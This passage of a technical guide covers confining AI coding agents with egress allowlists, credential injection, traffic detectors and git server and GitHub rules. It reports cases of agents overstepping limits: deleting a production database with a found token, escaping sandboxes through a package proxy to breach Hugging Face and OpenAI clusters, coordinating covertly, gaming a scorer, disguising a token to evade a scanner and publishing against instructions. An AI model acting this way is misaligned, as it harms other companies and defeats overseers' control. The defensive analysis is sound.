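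Claude Code has no equivalent list that an organisation can apply to all its members. Administrators can create shared environments and choose a default, but members keep their own environments. GitHub's arrangement is better for companies that need one enforceable list.

The form of an allowlist entry also affects how much access it grants. In Copilot's firewall, a domain entry covers every subdomain, while a full web address limits the agent to one path and everything below it. For an internal package server that hosts many projects, a full address is safer and hardly more work.

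Allowlists tend to grow because people add entries when a blocked connection interrupts their work. OpenShell shows blocked destinations to an operator, and any that the operator approves stay open until someone destroys the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes removing access during a session. The agent can start with access to the package registries, install its dependencies, and then lose that access before it continues its task. Few tasks need the registries throughout, so this causes little disruption, but an agent that later needs another package will have to ask for access again.

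### Keeping the secret out of the sandbox

A request that is harmless without a token can be destructive when sent with an administrator's token. Many teams put tokens in environment variables or files inside the sandbox, where every program the agent starts can read them. Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from a leak. An agent can get one by proving its identity to a service, but Cloudflare notes that many services don't support this.

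Credential injection keeps the token out of the sandbox. In Cloudflare's sandboxes, a program sends its request to a private code host without a token. A proxy intercepts the request, identifies the host, fetches the token from storage that the sandbox cannot reach, adds it and forwards the request. The proxy also identifies which sandbox made the request, so it can use a different token for each one.

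OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder that looks like a credential to ordinary programs. The proxy replaces it with the real secret only when the request's host, port and path match those the administrator set for it. Otherwise, the request gets a 403 error. Claude Code's cloud sessions use a similar method for GitHub, but they have no secrets store for other services. Anthropic advises against putting keys in environment variables because anyone who uses the environment can read them.

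Injection prevents theft of the secret, but a script that an attacker has planted in the sandbox can still act with the user's rights for as long as the session lasts, because the proxy adds the secret for any program allowed to send the request. The proxy therefore also needs rules that restrict methods and paths. One of Cloudflare's examples refuses everything except GET in a few lines of code. Injection also requires TLS termination, because the proxy has to decrypt the request before it can add the secret.

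Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes an open-source proxy by Joshua Waldrep that divides secrets and network access the other way round. The agent keeps its secrets but can reach the network only through the proxy, which has none. The proxy runs all outgoing traffic through eleven layers of checks, including a search for 48 credential patterns, which also decodes common ways of disguising text, and a limit on how much data may go to each domain. It blocks any request that it cannot read or finish checking in time. The surrounding system has to block the agent's direct network access, using the methods described in the previous section.

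Pipelock's approach is easier to adopt because programs can keep using the credentials they already have. Its protection is weaker, because a scanner can recognise a secret only in a form it knows. It can easily find an API key with a standard prefix, but it can't tell an ordinary password from any other word. Scanning also finds little sign of misuse in action 2, where a genuine token travels to the service that issued it, as in normal use. Injection is the better choice for services that work with it, and a scanner is useful for secrets that have to stay in the sandbox.

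### The PocketOS deletion

In spring 2026 an agent did the equivalent of action 2 against a hosting company's API. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account that the agent deleted the production database and its volume-level backups with one API call, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

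The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that the agent got access by looking for a token and finding one in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it was valid for the hosting provider's entire API, including deleting storage volumes. Crane says nothing warned the company of this when it created the token.

Railway, the hosting company, has confirmed the central facts. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the company changed its API because an agent deleted a production database with a long-lived, account-wide token from a developer's machine. The API used to delete immediately, but it now gives users 48 hours to undo a deletion, as Railway's dashboard had long done. Railway does not name the customer, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* connects the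 change to PocketOS and reports that PocketOS recovered its data.

A domain allowlist would have stopped the call only if Railway was not on it. Claude Code's Trusted list contains no Railway address, but a company that hosts its product on Railway might easily add one. A rule on methods and paths would not have helped much, because Railway's API uses GraphQL. The proxy would have had to read the request body to block the deletion while allowing changes to domains.

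Credential injection would have left the agent with no token to find, provided that the company had also removed the old copies. Removing them is the hard part, since nobody at PocketOS seems to have thought of this file as a danger. A separate sandbox with only the project's files stops the agent from searching the rest of the developer's disk, but the agent can still find a token in the project itself. Railway's delay on deletions is a useful backstop on its own because it works regardless of where a token turns up or which program uses it.

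### Detecting bad behaviour in the traffic

Rules apply to one request at a time, whereas *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to recognise harmful behaviour from the whole sequence of traffic that a tool produces. It focused on MCP tools containing hidden malicious code. One test tool correctly reported the time in Kolkata while its hidden code requested a network device's configuration. The tool's description, input and output all looked normal, so a tool gateway would have had no basis for blocking it.

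ShieldNet records the network packets during each tool call and decrypts web requests with a TLS-terminating proxy. It turns the recording into a list of events, such as name lookups and web requests. A small language model, trained on about 6,000 examples, then labels the list as harmless or as one of the known types of attack.

Yuan and colleagues collected 109 real MCP servers with 984 tools. A coding agent inserted attack scripts into the tools' code, covering 29 techniques that leave signs on the network, such as scanning for other machines or sending data out in small pieces. Another agent then used the harmless and the altered tools to handle ordinary requests. ShieldNet wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless traffic recordings. It wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless tools, counting a tool as flagged if at least one of its recordings was flagged. GPT-5.2, given the same traffic without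 special training, wrongly flagged 26.7% of the harmless tools.

Without decryption, ShieldNet falsely flagged 89.6% of harmless tools, up from 2.2% with it, because ordinary encrypted traffic looked like data theft. This is a strong argument that TLS termination is worth the trouble for teams that want to detect attacks as well as block destinations.

The headline score is less informative. Yuan and colleagues report a per-tool F1 of 0.998, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But an older detector that flagged every harmless tool scored 0.974, which implies that about 95% of the test cases were attacks. In real use, nearly all tool calls are harmless. At a false alarm rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 500 harmless calls a day would set off about four false alarms.

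The test may also be flawed. To confirm that each attack had run, the researchers built a marker, such as a ping to another machine, into every attack script and kept only the recordings in which it appeared. They do not describe removing the marker before training or testing, and an attack recording printed in the paper contains pings. The model may therefore have learned partly to spot the marker, which real attackers would not supply. The result without decryption suggests that it learned more than the marker, since the harmless recordings had no marker in either case. Repeating the test without the markers would show whether the model relied on them.

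ShieldNet made normal sessions take about 21% longer. In live use, it examines traffic in batches of 50 packets, so a small file or a password could leave the machine before it raises an alarm. It also misses harm that stays on the machine, such as deleted files. On this evidence, its alarms are better used to prompt a person to review a session than to cut connections automatically.

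## What can still happen through an allowed destination

A team that allows a destination usually has one use in mind, such as downloading packages or pushing to the company's own repositories, but the rule permits other uses too. Many sites on a typical allowlist serve thousands of unrelated customers, so an agent that can reach the company's account on one of them can usually reach other customers' accounts too. An agent that finds a flaw in an allowed service can also use that service's own network connections. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through a package service they were allowed to use, then broke into another company's systems.

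### Other people's accounts on an allowed site

A domain allowlist stops an agent from sending a file to an unknown host (action 3), but not from sending it to an unknown account on an allowed host. Suppose a company allows its code host so that agents can work on its repositories. An attacker's planted script could push the project's files to the attacker's own repository on that host. A proxy that checks only domain names would allow this like any other push. The script could also contain the attacker's own token, so tight limits on the company's tokens would not prevent the push.

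Cloud storage poses the same problem. The wildcard entries in Claude Code's default list, for example, allow traffic to every customer's storage as well as the cloud provider's own.

OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts in this way in May 2026. Some of OpenAI's research runs could reach web content only through a cache that OpenAI controlled. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents used the cache on 26 May to reach Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models, datasets and code. They found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository. One agent then used Hugging Face's hosting service to set up a small program that fetched other web pages on request, and agents ran a Google search through it. Apparently, none of this required a flaw in the cache or in Hugging Face. Allowlisting a site that runs its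 customers' programs is risky because those programs can open connections that the agent's own network rules would refuse.

An agent can also publish something when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. It was attempting a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. OpenAI had designed the sandbox to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. After an hour, this model found a weakness in the sandbox and opened the pull request in public.

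OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already read it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The model had to break out of its sandbox to reach GitHub, which was not an allowed destination. Most coding agents can already reach their code host, so one that followed the wrong instruction could publish its work without breaking out of a sandbox.

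The direct remedy is to restrict which customer accounts the agent can reach, as well as which sites. Google Cloud's guidance for coding agents includes two ways to do this. In the first, the company's egress proxy adds an organization restriction header to each request, listing the Google Cloud organizations whose resources the request may use, and Google refuses access to any others. Like credential injection, this requires TLS termination. The second, a principal access boundary, attaches the limit to an identity instead, such as the agent's own service account or the developer whose permissions it uses.

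If an agent uses a credential from outside the company, the header still applies because the proxy adds it to every request that leaves the company's network. The boundary doesn't apply, since a company can set limits only on its own identities. The header is therefore the better defence against a planted script that contains the attacker's token. The boundary is more useful when an agent with a company identity works somewhere the company's proxy does not cover. The header restricts everyone on the network, and a boundary on a developer's identity restricts the developer as well as the agent. Giving agents their own identities avoids restricting the developer through the boundary.

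Neither control stops an agent from copying a file into one of the company's own public storage areas, and both work only for Google Cloud.

On a code host, a rule on request paths, like the earlier one for "acme/shop", can partly do the same for API requests, and a git proxy can limit pushes in a similar way. Cloud storage is harder to restrict because the address usually identifies the storage area but not its owner. Without the provider's help, a team has to list its own storage areas one by one, which is tedious but much safer than using a wildcard.

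### Connections that an allowed service brings with it

Sandboxed agents often install software through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies. This is usually safer than letting agents contact the registries directly, but the proxy needs internet access and may have flaws. If a flaw lets an agent make the proxy send arbitrary requests, the agent gains the proxy's internet access. The sandbox's firewall records only connections to the proxy, which is an approved internal address.

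GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that if a program can take over an allowed destination, it can reach everything that destination can reach. GitLab argues that people usually judge an allowlist entry by what data could leave through it and overlook that the destination is a running service with its own bugs and connections. The same is true of services reachable from build machines and hosted sandboxes. Name lookups can also give an agent a way past network restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported that in September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot.

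### From a package proxy to Hugging Face

The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access. Agents installed packages through a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package proxy, that OpenAI hosted itself.

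During training, on 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory, the package proxy, asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the proxy to exchange messages. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a month later they used another to make themselves Artifactory administrators. Their activity overloaded the service, which went down on 4 July.

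OpenAI took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it, removed the credential all the agents had shared, and blocked the routes it knew they had abused. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July and blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses that day. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a flaw OpenAI had not known about.

A new message board appeared later on 8 July. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board up to 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents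 from one another, but their sandboxes shared one package service, and permission to install packages was enough to post. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so its figures are approximate.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. From 11 July agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its production servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines that run together). OpenAI reports that agents ran commands on 41 production workers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request and set off the repository's automated build,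 but the change never reached production.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after investigating an alert in its research systems. On the day of that alert, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

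The agents gained nothing from all this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. Agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had found the answers, which OpenAI's scorer did not do.

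An ordinary coding agent is probably much less likely to behave like this. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with its production harness and system prompt, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, though OpenAI was measuring its own product. An agent could still use this route, because a package proxy in an ordinary company can have the same kinds of flaws and the same internet access.

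### Limiting what a package proxy can do

GitLab recommends blocking every package proxy route that build clients never use, such as those for administration and configuration. OpenAI's fix in early July did part of this by blocking the routes that agents had already abused, and it also restricted the types of request agents could make. A rule that allows only downloads is stronger and would probably have blocked the requests agents used to post their messages.

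Even under that rule, an agent could still exploit flaws in the download function, which the client needs. Each agent's activity would also leave a trace in the shared cache, and METR found that agents first noticed one another through such traces. Giving each run its own package proxy would remove this connection, but it would require more servers and slow downloads.

Limiting the package proxy's own outbound connections would have done more to contain the July incident. If the proxy can contact only the registries it serves, an agent that controls it cannot use it to reach Hugging Face or an arbitrary web page. The limit has to be in a separate firewall because agents became administrators of Artifactory and could have changed a setting inside it. OpenAI has since added independent firewalls and controls that stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. The firewall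 should also restrict internal destinations, since the proxy may share a network with more sensitive systems.

The egress limit doesn't stop agents from reaching other people's accounts on an allowed destination. Anyone can publish to most public registries. During the July attack, agents stored credentials and attack files in an outside user's account on a platform that hosts software packages. A package proxy allowed to contact that platform could have fetched those files even under a strict allowlist.

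GitLab also suggests alerts for unusual traffic to a package proxy. Normally, connections are short, downloads are small and most requests succeed, so long connections, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist and any call to an administration route stand out.

OpenAI's experience suggests that getting someone to act on an alert is harder than raising one. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff must pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the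 alert is false. Small teams could adopt the same rule without buying anything.

Alerts that search for particular text are easier to evade. The long-running model that posted to GitHub once had a request blocked because a scanner detected an access token in it. The model then disguised the token to get past the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

GitLab's broadest recommendation is to treat any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as internet-facing. For a package proxy, this would mean installing security updates quickly, giving each client its own credential and storing no secrets that the service doesn't need. These measures remove known weaknesses and reduce what an intruder can take. But Hugging Face's systems were internet-facing, and the agents got in through unreported flaws for which no update existed. A team should therefore apply this standard in addition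 to the egress limit, not instead of it.

To set the egress limit, the team needs to know what each allowed service can reach. The network diagram may well be too out of date to show this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI now uses models to search its systems for unintended connections, among other weaknesses. A smaller team can start by running its sandbox's connection tests from the package proxy.

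Michael Dalton of OpenAI believes that such limits still work against capable agents. He told the Black Hat security conference in August that agents are "bounded by the privileges they can obtain and the systems they can communicate with", and argued that dividing networks into separate parts and giving each program only the access it needs are as vital as ever (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

The incident provides some evidence for this. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, and the agent got out only by exploiting Artifactory. At Hugging Face, an agent obtained one machine's credentials and could read information about that machine, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

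The problem with Dalton's bound is that an agent may be able to obtain far greater privileges than it starts with. In July, agents with permission to install packages gained administrator access at two companies. A team can find its own bound by assuming that the agent controls every service on the allowlist, then working out what those services can reach and which credentials they hold.

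## How a push works, and the rules a git server can apply

The git server receives the commits and the requested change to each branch. It can therefore distinguish the routine push of a feature branch (action 4) from one that overwrites the main branch (action 5) or contains a key (action 6), which a domain rule can't do.

### Commits, refs and two copies of the history

A commit records the project's files at one moment, a message, an author, and the IDs of its parents, the commits it directly follows. Git calculates the commit's own ID from all of this, so changing anything in an old commit produces a new commit with a different ID. A commit's ancestors are its parents, their parents, and so on.

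A ref is a named pointer to one commit. The main branch is the ref `refs/heads/main`, and its history is the commit it points to plus that commit's ancestors. Adding work moves the pointer forward to a descendant of the current commit, but moving it to a commit that isn't a descendant replaces the history.

An agent works in a clone, a full copy of the repository with its own refs. It can rewrite or delete anything there without affecting its colleagues. The server isn't involved in these changes, so no server rule can stop action 8, deleting uncommitted local work. The clone also stores the addresses of one or more remotes, which are copies of the repository elsewhere, usually including the team's shared one. According to Git's manual, a push updates the remote's refs from the local ones and sends the objects the remote needs to complete them.

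The team's rules apply only to its own repositories, so it still needs network controls against pushes to other people's.

### A push as a list of lines

For each ref that a push would change, the server gets one line with the old commit's ID, the new commit's ID and the ref's name. IDs are normally 40 characters long, and an ID of all zeros means "no commit". According to Git's manual, the push creates the ref if the old ID is all zeros and deletes it if the new ID is all zeros.

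Suppose the server's main branch consists of the commits a1, b2 and c3. An agent creates a feature branch called "fix-login" from c3 and adds two commits, d4 and e5. In its own copy of main, it also replaces c3 with a tidier version, f6, whose parent is b2:

```
a1 --- b2 --- c3 --- d4 --- e5
         \
          f6

main on the server:        c3
fix-login:                 e5
main in the agent's copy:  f6
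```

The agent could now send any of these lines:

| Old commit | New commit | Ref | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | d4 | `refs/heads/fix-login` | Creates the feature branch |
| d4 | e5 | `refs/heads/fix-login` | Adds a commit to the feature branch |
| c3 | f6 | `refs/heads/main` | Overwrites the history of main |
| e5 | 00 | `refs/heads/fix-login` | Deletes the feature branch |

The line that adds a commit and the line that overwrites main have the same form, so the server tells them apart by following the new commit's parents. On the feature branch, the parent of e5 is the old commit, d4, so the update only adds to what was there. Git calls this a fast-forward. On main, the server can follow f6 back to b2 and a1 but not to the old commit, c3. Because c3 is not an ancestor of f6, accepting the push would remove it from main. A server with a rule against overwriting accepts the update to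 the feature branch and refuses the one to main.

The git program on the agent's side makes the same comparison before it sends anything. If the update fails, git reports the branch as rejected with the reason "non-fast-forward", as adamchainz (2023) shows in *Git*. But the user can skip this check by forcing the push. In an example from Atlassian, a developer named Bob gets this error after rewriting his commits. He assumes his rewriting caused it and forces the push, which overwrites a colleague's work. A more careful option first checks whether the remote branch has changed since Bob last fetched it, but he has to choose to use it.

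An agent could easily make Bob's mistake. A check on command strings would have to recognise every way of forcing a push, including one inside a script. The server can identify an overwrite from the ancestry of the commits alone, even though the lines it receives don't record whether anyone forced the push.

### Settings and hooks on a git server

A plain git server accepts forced pushes unless configured otherwise. The setting `receive.denyNonFastForwards` makes it refuse any update that isn't a fast-forward, even if the user forces the push. Git turns this setting on by default only for repositories created as shared.

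With this setting alone, a user can still delete a branch and then create it again with a different history. Neither step counts as an overwrite, because a new branch has no old commit to compare against. *Introduce receive.denyDeletes* (Krüger, 2008) closed this gap by adding the `receive.denyDeletes` setting, which blocks the deletion. A team that wants to prevent action 5 therefore needs both settings.

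Both settings apply to the whole repository. This is stricter than many teams want, because developers often tidy up the commits on their own feature branches before a review. For finer rules, an administrator can install hooks, which are programs that the server runs at fixed points during a push:

| Hook | When it runs | What it receives | What a refusal rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| pre-receive | Once per push, before the server changes any ref | All the lines of the push | The whole push |
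| update | Once for each ref, just before the server changes it | The ref name, old commit and new commit | That ref only |
| post-receive | Once, after the server has changed the refs | The lines that succeeded | Nothing, because the changes have already happened |

Suppose the agent pushes commit e5 to "fix-login" and commit f6 to main in one request. If the pre-receive hook rejects the change to main, the server updates neither branch, but if the update hook rejects it, the server still updates "fix-login". Git's documentation suggests using the update hook to allow only fast-forward updates on chosen refs, so a team can protect main this way without restricting feature branches.

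The pre-receive hook runs before the server's own fast-forward check. It is a better place than the update hook to look for secrets, because Git holds the new commits in a temporary quarantine until the pre-receive hook finishes, and deletes them if the hook rejects the push. By the time the update hook runs, the commits are already in the server's main storage, and a rejection only stops the branch from pointing to them.

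Either hook can read the files in the new commits as well as the IDs. Git's handbook, *Pro Git*, gives an example in which server scripts check the format of commit messages and let only certain users change certain directories. A company could use the same method to let an agent's account change the source code but not the deployment scripts. However, the agent must not be able to edit the hooks, which may be possible if its account can log in to the server and run ordinary commands.

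Any text a hook prints appears on the client's screen. This may be the only explanation an agent gets for a refused push, so the message should include an alternative, such as pushing to a feature branch and opening a pull request.

### Branch rules on GitHub

Customers of GitHub's public service cannot install their own server hooks. Instead, administrators choose from built-in rules and group them into rulesets. Each ruleset applies to branches listed by name or matched by a pattern, such as every branch whose name starts with "releases/".

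According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a new branch ruleset blocks force pushes and deletions by default, so a ruleset that covers main stops action 5 with almost no configuration. These two rules protect only the chosen branches, while git's two equivalent settings protect the whole repository.

These two rules still let an agent push a harmful commit directly to main, because that push is an ordinary fast-forward. A team can prevent this by requiring a pull request for every change to main. GitHub then refuses direct pushes, and the work has to go through a feature branch.

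Several rulesets can cover the same branch. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, all their rules apply, along with any older "branch protection" rules, and when two rules differ, the stricter one applies. If one requires two reviews and another requires three, the branch needs three. An overlooked ruleset can therefore only make a branch harder to change. This is safer than how permissions combine in OpenShell's network policies, where an overlooked entry can allow more than the team intended.

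The bigger risk comes from exemptions. Each ruleset can have a bypass list of roles, teams and GitHub Apps (programs with their own access to repositories). If a developer is on the list and the agent pushes with the developer's credentials, GitHub exempts the agent too. Administrators can also edit or delete rulesets, so an agent that finds an administrator's token, as in action 2, could remove a rule that blocks its push. A server-side rule reliably restricts an agent only if the account it uses can't bypass or change the rule, which is the main reason to give agents their own credentials.

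Cost can be an obstacle for small teams. Rulesets are free for public repositories, but private ones need a paid plan.

### Limits on file paths

Branch rules do little about action 7, editing an automated-build file, until somebody tries to merge the edit. On GitHub, the edit can take effect before then, because a push to a feature branch can start a build that uses that branch's version of the file. The build machine then runs the commands in the edited file, possibly with access to secrets that the agent never had.

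A push ruleset can refuse the edit when it arrives. It applies to every push to the repository, whatever the branch, and can reject commits by the paths, extensions or sizes of the files they change. When GitHub released this feature, GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) gave build files as the example of something a team might want to protect. A ruleset for this purpose could look as follows:

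```json
{
  "name": "protect-build-files",
  "target": "push",
  "enforcement": "active",
  "rules": [
    {
      "type": "file_path_restriction",
      "parameters": {
        "restricted_file_paths": [".github/workflows/**/*"]
      }
    }
  ],
  "bypass_actors": []
}
```

With an empty bypass list, nobody can push a change to these files until an administrator relaxes the rule. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) describes a similar ruleset that always exempts one repository role. The exemption is more practical for a team whose build files change often, as long as no agent uses an account with that role. ghsioux also suggests protecting deployment scripts and the files that define a company's servers.

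The rule also covers forks (copies of the repository under other accounts), and only people who can bypass it in the original repository can bypass it in a fork. An agent therefore can't get around the rule by pushing the edit to a fork.

Push rulesets work only for private and internal repositories. A public project has to rely on reviews, and should check which pushes and pull requests can start a build. GitHub holds automated builds for its own cloud agent by default until a person with write access approves them. This approval step doesn't apply to an agent that pushes from a laptop with a developer's credentials, because GitHub treats the push as an ordinary one by the developer.

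### Scanning for secrets

To stop action 6, the server has to find the key before it accepts the commit. Once a key has reached a shared repository, anyone with read access may have copied it, so the safe response is to replace the key.

GitHub's push protection blocks pushes that contain tokens in the formats many services use, and organisations can add patterns for their own tokens. Like Pipelock's scanner, it usually misses ordinary passwords.

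By default, anyone who can push to the repository can override the refusal by giving a reason, such as that the secret is only for tests. An organisation can instead require a designated reviewer to approve each exception. This requirement matters much more when an agent uses a developer's account than when a careful developer does, because without it the agent may be able to grant its own exception.

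Deleting the key in a new commit doesn't solve the problem, because a push sends every commit the server lacks, including the earlier one that contains the key. The agent has to rewrite its local commits to remove the key. If it has never pushed those commits, it can do this without a force push, but a blanket ban on commands that rewrite history would prevent the rewrite.

GitHub says its cloud agent also scans the code it writes for secrets and security flaws, and compares new dependencies with a database of malicious and vulnerable packages. The agent then tries to fix what it finds before it completes the pull request. These checks need no extra licence, but they can be turned off for a repository. They also cover only this agent, whereas push protection covers every program that pushes to the repository.

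### Reviews and checks before a merge

A merge is the last point at which the server can keep a change out of main. Requiring a pull request is a weak control by itself, because GitHub's rule doesn't require anybody to approve it. Several further settings close particular gaps:

| Setting | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| At least one approval | The agent opens a pull request and merges it before anyone has read it |
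| New commits cancel earlier approvals | The agent adds commits after the review, and nobody reads them |
| Someone other than the last person to push must approve | The latest changes go in without a second person's approval |
| A code owner must approve | A reviewer who doesn't know the build system approves a change to it |
| Each automated check must come from a named app | The agent marks its own work as having passed |
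| The branch must be up to date with main | The change passes its tests against an old version of main and breaks the current one |

A rule can require automated checks, such as running the project's tests, that report their results to GitHub as a "status" on the commit. Anyone with write access to the repository can set any status, and an agent that can push feature branches normally has write access. If the rule accepts a status from any source, the agent could report success without running the tests. Naming the app that must report the result prevents this, but the setting is easy to overlook.

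A file in the repository lists code owners, the people or teams responsible for particular files. If a file has several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. The list file itself should also have an owner, or an agent could propose a change to it that any reviewer might approve. A newer GitHub setting names up to 15 teams and the files each of them must review. This setting is part of the ruleset, so a pull request can't change it. If an administrator sets the number of required approvals to zero, GitHub only notifies the team.

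A required approval is meant to bring in a second person. If an agent has its own account, the developer who gave it the task could approve its pull request without anyone else looking at the change. GitHub prevents this for its cloud agent by not counting the requester's approval. The agent also can't approve or merge anything. A company that gives another agent its own account has to enforce the same rule itself, for example by requiring two approvals.

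Whether reviewers notice a harmful change is a separate problem, and none of these settings can judge the quality of the code.

### Why hooks in the agent's own copy are not backstops

Git can also run hooks in the clone, before a commit or a push. A pre-push hook receives the local and remote refs and the commits they point to, which is nearly the same information a server hook receives. It can run the same scanner and stop the push if the scanner finds a key.

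Unlike server hooks, client hooks run on the client, where the user can turn them off. Git's commit and push commands both have a documented option that skips the relevant hooks. Git also ignores a hook file that isn't marked as executable, and a configuration setting can make it look for hooks in another directory. An agent that can edit the clone's files and settings can do any of these things, and might do so only because a slow or broken hook is keeping it from finishing a task. If the agent makes a change through the code host's API, no client hook runs, because there is no local commit or push.

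Many clones don't have the hooks, because git doesn't copy them when someone clones a repository. Atlassian's *Apply client side hook restrictions automatically while cloning the repositories* explains that hooks are programs, so if git installed them automatically, any repository a developer cloned could take control of the developer's machine. A team has to install the hooks separately in every clone, and a cloud agent may start with a new clone for each task.

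*Pro Git* concludes that a team should enforce its policies on the server. In its example, client scripts only warn developers that the server will refuse their push. Such warnings are still useful for agents, because a pre-commit hook can catch a key before it is committed, when removing it is much easier. Running the same scanner on the client and the server gives the agent an early warning and lets the server decide whether to accept the push.

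### FORGE and scans before a push

Checks in the harness can be much stricter than client hooks and still miss some pushes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that checks an agent's actions against fixed rules before they take effect. FORGE runs outside the model and records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others, so its rules can depend on earlier events in the session.

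In one case study, Palumbo and colleagues applied FORGE to Copilot Chat, the agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. Their policy blocks a push until every edit has passed a scan for secrets and a static analysis, which searches code for known types of flaw without running it. Edits to the project's list of dependencies must also pass a scan for vulnerable packages. A scan counts only if it runs after the edit. The policy uses the scanner's own output, so the agent can't unblock a push by wrongly claiming that a scan passed.

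In an example from the FORGE paper, an agent was asked to add a search function to a small web service. The agent wrote a database query that inserted the user's text directly, which would let an attacker change the query. The unit tests passed because none of them tried such an attack. When the agent tried to push, FORGE blocked the push and returned an instruction to run static analysis. The analysis found the flaw, the agent rewrote the query, and the push went through after all the required scans passed. Another rule blocks further edits once the agent has changed more than 1,000 lines without a passing static analysis, so that the agent finds problems before building too much on top of them.

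FORGE enforces its policy on tool calls. It recognises a push by the words "git push" in the terminal command, so a script that pushes would apparently not trigger the rule. It may also miss edits made by a script, because the policy has to list the tools that count as editing. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on FORGE intercepting every relevant action and doesn't cover actions outside the code they have instrumented. Their claim that prompt injection cannot bypass the gates holds for pushes that FORGE recognises, but an injected instruction could lead the agent to push in a way that FORGE doesn't recognise.

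Moving the scans to the git server would close this gap, since a script's push produces the same lines as any other. The server would also scan exactly what the agent sends. FORGE confirms that the scans covered the agent's recorded edits, but the commits might contain other changes. And the scanners would run on a machine the agent doesn't control. But some scanners read their exceptions from a file in the repository, so the team should protect that file with a path limit or a code owner.

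The server can't replace everything FORGE does, because it receives only finished commits. Those commits don't show whether the agent read an untrusted web page before writing the code, and the server can't instruct the agent to stop and scan after 1,000 lines. It can report a problem only when the agent pushes, perhaps after hours of work.

The secret scan has to run on the push, because a leaked key does damage as soon as it reaches the shared repository. Static analysis and the dependency scan make more sense as required checks before the merge. Static analysis can take minutes on a large project, and a flaw such as a bad database query usually does no harm until somebody merges and deploys it. This arrangement also suits GitHub's public service, where customers can't add their own scanners to a push but can require their results before a merge. The case for waiting until the merge is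 weaker for the dependency scan, because an automated build may install a vulnerable dependency from the feature branch. Teams whose builds have access to valuable secrets should hold the build until the dependency scan has passed.

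## Git proxies and credentials limited to one branch

A git server applies its rules to the account behind a push, so an agent that uses a developer's credential gets the developer's rights. A team can limit the agent by giving it a credential with fewer rights, or by putting a git proxy between the agent and the server to inspect each operation.

### What different credentials allow

The broadest credential in common use on GitHub is a classic personal access token with the "repo" scope, which lets the agent act as the developer in every repository the developer can use. NVIDIA asks for one in its OpenShell tutorial, so in that setup only the network policy confines the agent to one repository.

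A fine-grained token is limited to particular repositories and permissions. In *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token*, Schmid recommends one that covers only the repositories the agent needs, with write access to contents, pull requests and issues. An agent using the token still acts as the developer who created it.

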